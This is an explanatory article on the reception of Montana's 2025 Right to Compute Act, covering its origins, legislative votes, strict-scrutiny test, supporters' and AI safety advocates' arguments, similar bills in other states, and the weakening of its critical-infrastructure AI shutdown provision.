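# Reception and criticism of Montana's Right to Compute Act

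## What the act says and where it came from

The Right to Compute Act, a 2025 Montana law, limits how far state and local government may restrict the private ownership and use of computing tools, including artificial intelligence (AI). Any such restriction must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a standard that American courts otherwise reserve mainly for laws that burden fundamental rights. Montana was the first state to enact a law of this kind, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Free-market groups praised the bill as a check on AI regulation, while advocates of AI safeguards objected to the whole idea. In the first reported lawsuit under the act, the company CubCloud AI sued the city of Missoula on 4 November 2026 over a zoning change that blocks data centers (Fairbanks, *Missoula AI company sues city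 over data center restrictions*, 2026).

The sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, is a Republican state senator from Billings who had already written Montana's consumer data privacy law and, in 2023, led passage of one of the country's first laws protecting cryptocurrency mining. In Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, he said of access to computing, "We're trying to make that a fundamental right." He presented the bill as compatible with AI rules in Montana. "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," he said in the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*. In the same session, he co-sponsored three bills by a Democratic representative, Jill Cohenour, including one on the use of AI in health insurance decisions.

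### From crypto mining to a right to compute

The idea is older than the current argument over AI. Pluribus News traces it to campaigns for a right to use cryptography and, later, to the cryptocurrency industry's efforts to protect mining, in which people earn digital coins by running computers that secure a blockchain network. The closest precedent in Montana is Zolnikov's 2023 mining law. Part of that law, codified as the Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), bars cities and counties from placing requirements on mining businesses that they do not also place on data centers, from keeping those businesses out of industrial zones, and from stopping people from mining at home except through noise ordinances. A companion provision, the Montana Legislature's *Digital asset mining ratemaking* (2023), forbids the state's utility regulator to create a class of unduly discriminatory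 electricity rates for miners.

The mining law covers one industry and names the local rules it forbids. The broader claim that computing itself deserves protection had a different source. John Villasenor asked in *Scientific American* in September 2023 whether the First Amendment confers a "right to compute", and a month later Steve Cobb published an article under that name. Cobb is a former New Hampshire resident who lives in Germany and works for an AI startup based in Dubai. He later launched a campaign website and wrote a model policy. By January 2024 the startup Haltia.AI was also promoting the campaign, and TechBuzz Ireland's *Haltia.AI Advocates for #RightToCompute* (2024) described the campaign's central claim as a human right to use a computer for any purpose.

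The campaign bases its case on the analogy in the title of its website, Right to Compute's *Compute is to thought as the printing press was to speech*. It argues that if a printing press amplifies speech, then a computer augments thought, and a government that rations computing power restricts thinking. On the site, the campaign mainly criticizes rules that apply once training an AI model uses more than a set amount of computation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set that threshold at 10^26 operations for most models, and the European Union's AI Act set one at 10^25. The campaign objects that officials can change both numbers without going back to a legislature.

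It is uncertain how much of this reached Montana directly. Keith Ammon, a New Hampshire representative, credited Cobb with the idea for a constitutional amendment in that state. Pluribus News reported that the Montana bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state, and Right to Compute also acknowledges this. Neither account says the Montana drafters worked from Cobb's model policy. Most likely, Cobb's campaign and the Frontier Institute belonged to the same small movement, and the institute did the work on this bill. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes template bills for state legislators, later adopted a nearly identical model act.

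The people involved were also reacting to different measures. Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute told Pluribus News that the Montana bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI-related bills that appeared in the states in 2024. Cobb worried most about a California bill that would have placed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Ammon had Biden's order in mind. Only Avery was speaking for the Montana bill, although its preamble criticizes "far-reaching restrictions" from both federal and state governments. The preamble also acknowledges that technology industry leaders see some uses of powerful computing as a high risk to public health and safety.

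Montana's legislative staff assigned a drafter to the bill on 23 September 2024, when Biden's order was in force and the California bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. Newsom vetoed it six days later, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order on taking office in January 2025. Of the three threats, only the other states' pending bills remained by the time Zolnikov introduced his bill.

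### Passage

Zolnikov introduced Senate Bill 212 on 24 January 2025. The Senate's energy and technology committee heard it on 30 January and amended it on 25 February, and the House business and labor committee heard it on 13 March. The votes below come from LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), and the party splits come from Olness and Dietrich's *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Second reading is the vote after floor debate, and third reading is the final vote.

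| Date (2025) | Stage | Total vote | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Senate committee | 13–0 | all in favor |
| 28 February | Senate second reading | 50–0 | 18–0 |
| 1 March | Senate third reading | 50–0 | 18–0 |
| 21 March | House committee | 20–0 | 8–0 |
| 27 March | House second reading | 61–39 | 3–39 |
| 28 March | House third reading | 61–38 | 3–38 |

The State Policy Network, an association of free-market think tanks, says that the act passed with broad bipartisan support. This is true of the Senate and both committees, but on the House floor every Republican voted for the bill and all but three Democrats voted against it. All eight Democrats on the House committee had supported it six days earlier, so at least five of them reversed their votes. LegiScan records no amendment after the Senate committee's, so House Democrats rejected the same text that Senate Democrats had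 approved unanimously. The roll calls don't include reasons for the votes. The published histories list the two hearings but not the witnesses, so they don't show whether anyone testified against the bill.

Gianforte signed the bill on 16 April and the state assigned its chapter number a day later, according to both LegiScan and Olness and Dietrich, who draw on the legislature's bill-tracking system. A campaign press release, carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025), dates the signature to 17 April, probably because the news broke that day. More seriously, the release mistakenly presents wording from the January draft as the law, including a duty to be able to shut down AI systems that run critical infrastructure. The enacted version requires only a risk management policy.

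### The right and the test

Montana's constitution protects the right to acquire, possess and protect property (Article II, section 3) and freedom of expression (Article II, section 7). In section 2 of the enrolled *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature found that these rights also "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computational resources. The finding interprets the constitution without amending it, whereas Ammon's proposal in New Hampshire would have added a right to compute to that state's constitution.

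The act's operative rule, in Section 3, is that government actions restricting people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act doesn't use the term "strict scrutiny", but this is the language of that test, which differs from the one courts normally apply to business and property rules.

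American courts apply rational basis review to ordinary economic regulations, such as building codes and licensing requirements. The law stands if a judge can conceive of any legitimate reason for it, including one the lawmakers never mentioned, and the challenger has to rule out all such reasons. Strict scrutiny puts the burden on the government, which must show that the law serves a compelling interest and fits it so closely that no less restrictive rule would work.

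Suppose a town forbids residents to run more than two kilowatts of computers at home because overloaded wiring starts fires. The ban would survive rational basis review, since fire prevention is a legitimate aim and a lighter load plausibly means fewer fires. It would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny. Preventing fires is important enough, but the town could inspect the wiring instead, and the ban also applies to households whose wiring is sound.

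Courts already apply strict scrutiny to many laws that restrict speech because of its content. The act therefore adds the most protection when a rule concerns equipment, energy, land or commerce and a court would otherwise defer to the government.

Section 3 contains a clause that makes its scope uncertain. After describing government actions that restrict computing, the sentence continues "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read this as declaring that every restriction on lawful computing infringes the two rights, so that the strict test always applies. It could also read it as a condition, so that the test applies only if a challenger first proves an infringement of property or expression. Section 2 supports the broader reading, because it applies the same standard to "any restrictions" and omits the clause. The narrower reading,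 however, gives the clause a legal effect. The act also leaves "lawful purposes" undefined, so a government defending a ban could argue that the banned use is no longer lawful. If courts accepted that argument for any new prohibition, section 3 would protect very little.

### How far the definitions reach

The Montana Legislature defined computational resources as tools, technologies, systems or infrastructure that facilitate any form of computation or data processing, along with the storage, transmission, creation or use of information. They may be "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", so the definition, read literally, covers filing cabinets as well as laptops and data centers. The examples include hardware, sensors, machine learning, quantum applications and cryptography, where the movement began.

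The act defines "government actions" nearly as broadly. The term covers laws, ordinances, regulations, policies, permits, tests and administrative practices that restrict the common or intended use of a computational resource by its owner or the owner's invitees. A city that requires a company to get a permit before switching on its servers has thus taken a government action, even if it grants every permit. A "government entity" is any unit of state government, including counties, cities and towns, and any branch or office of state or local government. Private restrictions, such as an employer's ban on chatbots or a software company's terms of use, fall outside the act. The act does not set a penalty, name an agency to enforce it or specify who may sue.

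By contrast, the act defines a compelling government interest narrowly, as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. Courts applying strict scrutiny usually ask about the government's purpose and its methods separately, but the act puts part of the question about methods into its definition of a compelling interest. In the home computer example, inspections would be enough to prevent fires, so a court following the definition literally would have to hold that fire prevention is not a compelling interest. The town would lose either way, so this may matter little in practice.

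Four examples follow the definition, in a list that is expressly open-ended. The first is ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by an AI system has a risk management policy. The second is acting against conduct that deceives or defrauds the public. The third is protecting individuals, especially minors, from people who distribute deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content knowing what it is. The fourth is preventing or ending common law nuisances created by physical data centers. A nuisance is a use of property that unreasonably harms neighbors or the public, as constant loud noise can. A government that invokes one of these examples has a strong argument that its purpose is important enough. It must still show that its rule is necessary and narrow, so a ban on all image-generating software would not pass just because some people use it to make deepfakes.

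The original bill limited government more strictly than the enacted law does. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) originally allowed restrictions only for an interest "in public health or safety." That limit was hard to reconcile with the bill's own list, which included fraud, a mostly financial harm. The final version refers to protecting the public in general, so a state agency or a city can cite more purposes, including consumer protection. The original also counted fees as government actions, but the enacted definition omits them. A city can now argue that the test doesn't apply to a charge on computing equipment, although a challenger could reply that the ordinance imposing the charge still counts as a government action.

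### Federal law and intellectual property

Under preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and state law generally overrides conflicting city and county ordinances. Zolnikov's 2023 mining law specifies which rules local governments may not make. The Right to Compute Act instead sets a standard that local rules must meet, and a city may not learn whether its ordinance meets that standard until a judge rules.

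Under Section 6, nothing in the act preempts federal laws. No state law could, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. The act could do little about one of the movement's original grievances, because a valid federal rule with the same compute thresholds as Biden's order would still apply in Montana. Section 5 preserves rights and remedies under federal and state intellectual property law, including patents, copyright, trademarks and trade secrets. If a publisher sues an AI developer for copying its books, the developer cannot use Montana's declared right to use algorithms as a defense.

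## The case made by libertarian groups and industry

The act's supporters, almost all of them free-market think tanks and advocacy groups, value it mainly for the test in section 3, which requires the government to justify its restrictions on lawful computing. Most of their detailed arguments come from testimony for similar bills in Ohio and New Hampshire, given after Montana passed its law. Those arguments apply to Montana only where the bills' wording matches the act's.

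Praise for Montana's own law was warm and mostly brief. The Mountain States Policy Center's *Right to compute* called it "great news for innovation, property rights, and economic freedom". Lee and Castro's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* recommended it to other legislatures as a model. Like the campaign's press release, it credited the law with a guarantee of human control over AI-run infrastructure that the enacted version lacks. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, had made the same mistake in a March 2025 op-ed, which accompanies the institute's *Support for H.B. 392* (2025). Some of the praise for the act's balance relied on this guarantee, which the Senate committee had removed three weeks before the op-ed appeared.

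### The burden of proof

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute in Washington, told Pluribus News that a right to compute "essentially reverses the burden of proof on digital innovators", who become "innocent until proven guilty". Thierer did not help write the bill but had advocated a "freedom to innovate" for 34 years, according to the R Street Institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*.

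If a state required a license to sell an AI tutoring program, the state would have to show that unlicensed programs cause serious harm and that a lighter rule, such as a warning label, would not prevent it. The company would not have to discredit the requirement. ALEC Action, the advocacy affiliate of the American Legislative Exchange Council, made the same point in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), arguing that citizens should not have to petition an agency to establish that a technology is lawful.

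Thierer's comparison with criminal law goes a little too far. Businesses in Montana could already run any software that no law forbade, without proving anything. The act changes what happens when someone challenges a government restriction. Even then, on the narrower reading of section 3, the challenger would first have to prove that it infringed property or expression.

### Computing as property and speech

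Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute, the think tank behind the bill, justified this heavy burden by telling Pluribus News that "the use of technology is an extension of fundamental rights."

NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet businesses, argued in its testimony for New Hampshire's bill that the rights to speak, innovate and own property now depend on the right to use technology. A state that limits what people may do with a computer also limits what they can write, design or sell with it, and the computer itself is property.

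This argument is most persuasive for software and people's own machines, where a restriction can directly stop someone from creating or publishing something. The act adds the most protection against rules about land, energy or equipment, but there supporters must rely mainly on the argument's property half, and courts have traditionally let governments regulate property much more than speech.

### Punishing conduct, not tools

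Steve Cobb, whose campaign preceded the Montana bill, summed up a third argument when he told Pluribus News, "We already have laws against doing bad things." Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute expanded on it in an explainer for the State Policy Network. They say that a driver who speeds while following Google Maps still gets a ticket, and a thief who steals through a website is still a thief. They conclude that the state should punish the speeding and the theft rather than regulate the software.

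Barkley and Chinault's main example of an infringement is a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. The state would be regulating the family's access to computing power whether or not they had harmed anyone. They say that California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed, moved in this direction because its duties depended on a system's scale, but they acknowledge that its thresholds were meant to reach only the largest developers. They worry about the precedent, because once a legislature has accepted a computing threshold, a later one can lower it. That is possible, but their example predicts what future laws might do rather than describing the California bill.

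ALEC has turned the argument into a separate template bill on discrimination. Morabito (2026) explains in *State AI Policy Toolkit* that the bill would confirm that already illegal discrimination stays illegal when someone uses AI to commit it. For example, an employer who rejects applicants because of their race would break the same law whether a manager or a program sorted the applications.

Supporters accept one kind of preventive rule. Barkley and Chinault endorse risk management policies and human override mechanisms for AI that runs critical infrastructure. So they object to preventive rules outside especially sensitive settings. Much of the disagreement with advocates of AI regulation is about how many systems count as especially sensitive.

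### Small firms and open-source developers

Avery told Pluribus News that requirements on AI developers and deployers could stifle startups and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Morabito, some states have considered duties for every level of the supply chain, from developers such as OpenAI to software vendors to small businesses that only use the product. A risk assessment costs a company with ten employees a much larger share of its revenue than it costs Google. NetChoice warned that the burden of compliance alone can turn such rules into "de facto bans", whatever lawmakers intended.

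Open-source developers have a further problem because they cannot supervise what strangers do with a model once it is public. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made a similar point about AI companies generally in *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025). It argued that a company could not comply with a law that punished it for what its users chose to generate.

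The argument about fixed costs is sound, but Barkley and Chinault don't estimate what AI rules cost a small firm. The number of bills introduced can also make the threat look larger than it is. By Morabito's count, state legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 118. The act also gives small firms no special protection. A large company can invoke the strict test as readily as a student can, and it can better afford the lawsuit.

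### Investment and data centers

Supporters also expect a right to compute to attract business. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argued in *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* that states with stable, welcoming policy will compete better for data centers, jobs and improvements to the power grid. Prabhakar (2025) made a similar case for Ohio in *A smart AI rule to run in the AI race*, describing the state as an alternative to Silicon Valley and Northern Virginia that must offer investors certainty.

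Thierer (2026) makes the fullest version of this case in *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*. He compared the United States, which mostly left internet companies free to experiment, with the European Union, which regulated them more heavily. America has 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies by market value, and Europe has two. Thierer warned that states adopting European-style AI rules would drive innovators away during a technological race with China, and he presented Montana's law as a counterweight.

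The gap between the two economies is real, but they also differ in capital markets, languages and legal systems, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap regulation caused. It shows even less about one state competing with its neighbors under the same federal law. Thierer does not name a project that came to Montana because of the act. The act also provides less certainty than supporters suggest, because a data center developer may have to sue to find out whether a restrictive ordinance is valid, and construction can stall in the meantime.

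### Where companies stand

NetChoice's testimony on New Hampshire's bill is the clearest statement from the technology industry. In Ohio, the state Chamber of Commerce testified in favor, as did Americans for Prosperity, the Buckeye Institute and other free-market groups. The witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* includes no AI developers or data center companies.

No major AI developer or data center operator appears to have taken a public position on Montana's act. The companies visibly connected to it are small. Haltia.AI promoted Cobb's campaign before the bill existed, and CubCloud AI is suing under the act. A speaker from the chipmaker NVIDIA appeared at ALEC's annual meeting in July 2026, but ALEC lists his subject only as the growth of AI. Large companies often leave lobbying to trade associations, so their silence is weak evidence of what they want.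 Still, the public case for the act has come from think tanks and associations, with little testimony from the firms it would protect.

### Disagreement over the exceptions

Supporters disagree about how far the government should be able to restrict computing. In October 2025, two of them asked an Ohio committee, a day apart, to change the definition of a compelling interest in that state's bill.

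In the Abundance Institute's letter of 27 October, Barkley wanted Ohio to adopt Montana's narrower definition. He warned that Ohio's looser wording could let regulators justify broad restrictions in the name of safety or convenience. He also suggested adding a section on how people and companies could dispute a violation, which Montana's act lacks too.

Reason Foundation called Ohio's bill an excellent start but objected to two of its exceptions. One covered harmful AI-generated content without specifying who must have created it, so Reason feared the state could punish the company behind a model instead of the person who misused it. Montana's act largely avoids this problem because its example concerns a person who distributes the material knowing what it is.

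Reason's other objection does apply to Montana. It feared that hostile local governments would use an exception for public nuisances to raise energy rates and extract revenue from data centers after they were built. Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026) raised the same concern about wording identical to Montana's. A town might approve a data center, elect a new council and then declare the building a nuisance. Reason proposed settling nuisance questions before approval and ruling them out afterward. That would protect the developer's investment, but neighbors often cannot know how loud cooling equipment will be until it is running. Montana's wording already gives developers some protection, since it covers common law nuisances and a council probably cannot create one just by calling something a nuisance.

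The committee sided more with Barkley. The amended bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, uses Montana's phrase about an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public". It keeps an exception for public nuisances, and its exception for AI-generated content still does not specify who is responsible. The bill's limits apply to state agencies and local governments but, unlike those in Montana's act, expressly exclude the general assembly, so Ohio's legislators could still pass whatever AI laws they liked. Reason had praised the original bill for making a legislature weigh the burdens of its own proposals.

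ALEC has since moved toward a compromise on data centers. At its July 2026 meeting, its members approved a statement of principles against outright bans and moratoria. According to ALEC, the statement also says that other electricity customers should not have to pay for the load that large data centers create.

### The model act and the bills in other states

ALEC's model act, the *Right to Compute Act*, dates from August 2025, four months after Gianforte signed Montana's law. Morabito says Montana's law helped inspire it. The model act repeats most of Montana's text almost word for word, including the ambiguous clause in section 3 about infringing fundamental rights. Its main omission is Montana's requirement for a risk management policy for AI-controlled infrastructure. It lists such a policy as an example of a compelling interest, so a state could still require one.

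New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. Representative Keith Ammon's constitutional amendment, CACR 6, would have declared that the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed". A House committee voted 17–0 against it in November 2025, and the full House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute*. On the same day, the House received House Bill 1124, which proposed an ordinary statute with Montana's test. At the bill's hearing, Ammon had an AI tool testify aloud to the committee, according to Barkley and Chinault.

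In New Hampshire, a House committee supported HB 1124, a right-to-compute bill, 15–0, and the House passed it by voice vote on 11 March, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May, as its own committee had recommended 5–0. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists the bill as one that did not become law. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 96 written submissions against the bill and 11 in favor. People who send in comments are not a representative sample, and the senators' votes do not show their reasons.

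The committee reported Ohio's bill with amendments on 10 June 2026, the last step recorded in FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The Ohio House of Representatives had not passed the bill by August, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the two-year session closes at the end of December.

South Carolina's H. 4657 went to a House committee in January 2026, according to the South Carolina General Assembly, and LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) listed no further action by June. A 2025 Idaho bill took a different approach, forbidding state and local laws that disrupt the development or use of AI. Lee and Castro found no action on it after it was referred to a Senate committee.

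Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* also listed South Dakota, probably by mistake for South Carolina. In 2026, the South Dakota Legislature instead enacted the *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens*, which aims to protect residents from higher utility costs and clarifies the authority to regulate data centers.

No second state appears to have enacted a right to compute, and legislators have become less eager to court data centers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that about 98 of the 308 data center bills he reviewed in 2025 created or increased incentives, compared with about 54 of 473 for the 2026 sessions. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group. His count does not explain any particular vote on a right to compute, but it suggests that the promise of attracting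 data centers, one of the supporters' main arguments in 2025, had become less persuasive by the time other states considered copying Montana.

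## Objections from AI safety advocates: blocked rules and a weak infrastructure duty

Advocates of AI safety rules object to the strict test that supporters value most, because it could stop Montana from regulating a dangerous AI system before it hurts anyone. A second objection is that the act's only safety duty, which covers AI that controls critical infrastructure, requires little of the companies using it. Few AI safety organizations appear to have addressed Montana's act directly, so much of the case against it has to be drawn from the text of the act.

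### Acting before the harm

The most direct criticism came in early 2025, before the bill passed, when Eric Gastfriend called the right-to-compute concept "deeply out of touch" in a statement to Pluribus News. Gastfriend was then executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants AI rules to protect the public and support competition. He said polls consistently show overwhelming public support for some AI rules, and that policymakers should not repeat the mistake they made with social media by acting too late or not at all.

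The polling argument is fairly weak. Someone can want rules for AI and also want the government to justify them, and people protect rights partly so that majorities cannot easily override them. The argument about timing is much stronger. Section 3 requires a restriction to be "demonstrably necessary", which is easiest to show after something has gone wrong, but many safety advocates think the worst risks of AI have not happened yet. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute thinks the government should wait for evidence of harm. In a March 2025 column attached to the institute's Ohio testimony, he wrote that the state should limit freedom only when it demonstrably harms others, "not based on hypothetical risks."

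Gastfriend did not name a Montana rule that the bill would block. Gizmodo reported a similar warning from unnamed critics that such laws could mainly benefit large corporations by limiting what states and cities can do about AI projects. Cornerstone's tally of submissions against New Hampshire's near-identical bill does not include the writers' reasons, and some may have objected because of data centers or electricity bills.

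At least one supporter agrees with the critics about the act's effect. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute*, a newsletter essay praising the law, predicts that states will usually win challenges to their rules on how companies develop AI models or who may use them, because courts will presume that the legislature studied the issue, but says this is "not so in Montana."

A law can also discourage regulation before any court applies it. Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, interviewed Mark Morse, chair of the Yellowstone County Commission, about a proposed 5,000-acre data center. "We don't know what we have the power to do," Morse said. Similar uncertainty could make a state agency with few lawyers hesitate over an AI safety rule. No published account describes a Montana agency dropping such a rule because of the act.

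### An example: safety tests for a powerful model

Suppose the legislature has given a Montana agency general authority over technological risks to public safety, and the agency adopts a rule for the most powerful AI models. Before deploying one in the state, a company must test whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and must send the agency the results. One company sues under the act.

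The court would first have to decide whether the rule restricts the lawful use of a computational resource. The Montana Legislature expressly included tests, conditions and permits in its definition of government actions, and a company cannot use its model as intended until it finishes a test required before release. Section 3 protects the ability to "privately own or make use of" computational resources, and the agency could argue that "privately" describes the use as well as the ownership, in which case selling a model to thousands of customers may not qualify. The company would reply that it is a private owner using its own property, and it would probably win this point. On the narrower reading of section 3, however, it would also have to prove that the rule infringed its rights to property or expression.

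The agency could more easily defend a rule that only required companies to publish their test results after release. Complying would take some work, but the rule would not delay or prevent anyone's use of a model.

If the testing rule does restrict lawful use, the agency needs a compelling interest. None of the act's four examples mentions weapons or cyberattacks, but the list is open-ended, and preventing mass deaths is about as important a purpose as a government can have. The company would concede this and argue that the agency had not shown that its model made such deaths more likely. That would be hard to show before testing, because the test is meant to find out whether the model is dangerous. The agency could offer results from earlier models and expert testimony. No court appears to have interpreted the act, so it is unclear how much evidence a Montana judge would require.

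The last question is whether a less restrictive rule would work. The company could suggest that the agency rely on existing laws against hacking and weapons, or require reports of serious incidents after release. The agency could convincingly reply that both take effect only after someone has misused the model, and that prosecution cannot undo harm such as an epidemic. Its case would be weaker if the company had already run the same tests elsewhere, because repeating them in Montana would add cost and little protection.

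A testing rule would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving if it accepted existing test results, covered only models that could plausibly have the dangerous abilities, and set a deadline for the agency's review. A rule that barred anyone from releasing a chatbot without the agency's permission would probably fail. Under rational basis review, a court would probably uphold both rules. The act leaves room for some safety testing, but the agency would need good evidence, narrow drafting and the money to defend a lawsuit. If the legislature ordered the tests itself, the company would also have to show that the act could bind a later legislature.

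### Barkley's replies

Writing for the James Madison Institute in December 2025, Barkley denied that a right to compute means a hands-off approach to AI. He said that it "merely forbids broad, preemptive bans on tools" and leaves the state free to act against fraud, harassment and safety risks. This understates the act's reach, because Section 3 applies to any government action that restricts lawful computing, including the testing rule in the example, which does not ban anything.

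Barkley also addressed the worry that the right would keep regulators from responding as AI changes. He acknowledged that it adds a barrier, but said they could still regulate if they had a compelling reason. The example partly supports him, because a narrow testing rule might pass the test. Two months earlier, however, he had recommended Montana's definition of a compelling interest to Ohio legislators because, he said, it would protect the right "except in truly extraordinary circumstances". If Montana courts read the definition that way, very few safety rules would survive, so his reassurance to critics depends on judges applying it less strictly.

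His better argument is that laws against harmful conduct last longer than technical mandates that "hard‑code today's assumptions." This is a fair criticism of rules based on computing power, since developers may later be able to build models with the same abilities using much less of it. Rules based on tests for particular dangerous abilities avoid most of this problem because they apply regardless of how much computing power a model required.

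Barkley rejected the complaint that it is too early to protect a technology that nobody fully understands, saying that the right already exists. He thinks old rights apply to computing just as the First Amendment, written before anyone imagined the internet, applies to speech online. But Montana's constitution already protected property and expression when people used computers. The act mainly adds a strict legal standard for rules that courts would otherwise review leniently, and his comparison does not explain why a rule requiring a safety test for an AI model should have to meet that standard.

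### From a shutdown requirement to a written policy

The act's one safety requirement, in section 4, was much stronger when Zolnikov introduced the bill. The comparison below uses the Montana Legislature's texts of the January bill and the enrolled act.

| | Introduced bill | Enacted act |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure | Only a "critical" AI system that does so |
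| Human control | Deployer must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Operating without the AI | Policy must include a fallback mechanism and a redundancy and mitigation plan | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Deployer must implement it, test it and review it every year | Deployer must develop it after deploying the system |
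| Federal plans | No provision | A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough |
| Filing, audits and penalties | None | None |

Zolnikov requested the change himself. His name is on the Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment, which the Senate committee adopted in February 2025. The document gives no reason for the change, and he does not appear to have explained it publicly. Infrastructure operators may have considered the shutdown requirement expensive or risky. Suddenly disabling an AI system can itself cause an outage, and the original bill required deployers to take such disruptions into account. No public record confirms this motive.

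Some press accounts describe the abandoned version of the bill as the law. Western Montana News' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* reported that the act required a shutdown mechanism and annual reviews. Zhukova (2025), in *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute*, quoted the enacted section 3, omitting its clause about infringing fundamental rights, but then described both deleted requirements as part of the act. The bill's short title may have added to the confusion. LegiScan gives the short title as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", as do Olness and Dietrich, although the enrolled act's full title mentions only a risk management policy.

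### What a deployer has to do

Zhukova called the act "half-baked" because it creates no oversight body, sets no penalties and leaves enforcement to drawn-out lawsuits. Her example was a company that ignores the shutdown requirement. The act has no such requirement, but her criticism also applies to the written policy it does require. If a deployer never produces one, the act does not say who may complain or what happens next. Someone injured in an accident might cite the missing policy as evidence of negligence, but that would come too late to prevent the injury. The deleted version had the same gap, so the amendment weakened the duty but did not make it harder to enforce.

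Zhukova is the main named critic of section 4. The other problems follow from the section's wording, and critics do not appear to have raised them in print.

Section 4 requires the deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI system, to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system", but it sets no deadline. A water company could still be working on its policy a year after switching on an AI system, and a court would have to decide whether that was too long. Even a prompt policy comes after the system has started running the facility, when the company has already made most of the important choices about safety. The act also requires the deployer only to develop the policy, whereas the original bill used the word "implement".

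The policy must be reasonable, and whoever writes it must consider guidance from a recognized framework. The first one listed is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that publishes technical standards. The framework is a voluntary guide, first released in 2023, with four functions. An organization assigns responsibility for AI risks (govern), works out where and how a system could cause harm (map), assesses those risks with tests and other evidence (measure), and decides what to do about them (manage). The framework does not set a pass mark or require a shutdown switch.

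A deployer that "considers" this guidance can reject parts of it, as long as the resulting policy is still reasonable. Two companies with the same equipment can therefore adopt very different precautions and both comply. Because section 4 refers to the latest version of the framework, the guidance can improve without a new law, which Barkley praised as "governance that adapts as best practices evolve".

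The section also cites an "ISO/IEC 4200 artificial intelligence standard". The drafters almost certainly meant ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI systems. The mistake probably has no legal effect, because deployers may instead use any other nationally or internationally recognized AI risk framework. It appeared in the February amendment, and nobody corrected it before the governor signed the bill.

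The sentence about federal plans could matter more. It provides that a plan prepared under federal requirements "constitutes compliance with this section", but it does not require the plan to address AI. On a literal reading, a federally required plan for storms or equipment failures might be enough, though a judge could reasonably conclude that the legislature meant a plan covering the risks of the AI system.

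### Which AI systems count

Section 4 applies only to "critical" AI, which the act defines as a system designed and deployed to make, or be a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". The act does not define that term.

The phrase has a more specific meaning in other AI legislation. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination defined it as a decision with a significant effect on, for example, whether someone gets a job, a loan, housing or insurance. Several of Montana's exemptions also closely resemble Colorado's, so the drafters may have borrowed from that law or from a bill based on it. A definition written for hiring and lending fits infrastructure badly, because an AI system that sets the chlorine level in a city's water could poison thousands of people without deciding whether anyone gets a job or a loan.

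The exemptions narrow the duty further. They cover AI intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, prepare for an assessment, or detect patterns in decisions and departures from those patterns. They also cover many kinds of ordinary software, including spreadsheets, spam filters, databases and cybersecurity tools, along with "similar technologies". Most of these exemptions are sensible, since software such as a spell-checker doesn't need a risk policy.

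The exemption for systems that communicate in natural language is harder to justify. It covers technology that answers questions, makes recommendations or "generates other content", if an acceptable use policy prohibits unlawful content. The drafters probably had chatbots in mind. But companies now build agents by connecting the same language models to other software, so the text a model generates can include commands to machines. A company could argue that such an agent is exempt even when it operates pumps or valves. The state would have to respond that a system controlling equipment does more than provide information, but the exemption does not clearly make that distinction.

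### The duty applied to a power grid

A utility might use AI to balance electricity supply and demand. The system would adjust generators throughout the day and, in an emergency, determine which neighborhoods lose power. The State Policy Network's description of Ohio's bill uses grid management as its example of AI-controlled infrastructure.

The duty applies at a "critical infrastructure facility", which the act defines by reference to section 82-1-601 of the Montana Code. Zhukova gives electric substations, water treatment facilities, oil refineries and gas compressor stations as examples of critical infrastructure. If the AI operates the utility's substations, the facility requirement should be easy to meet.

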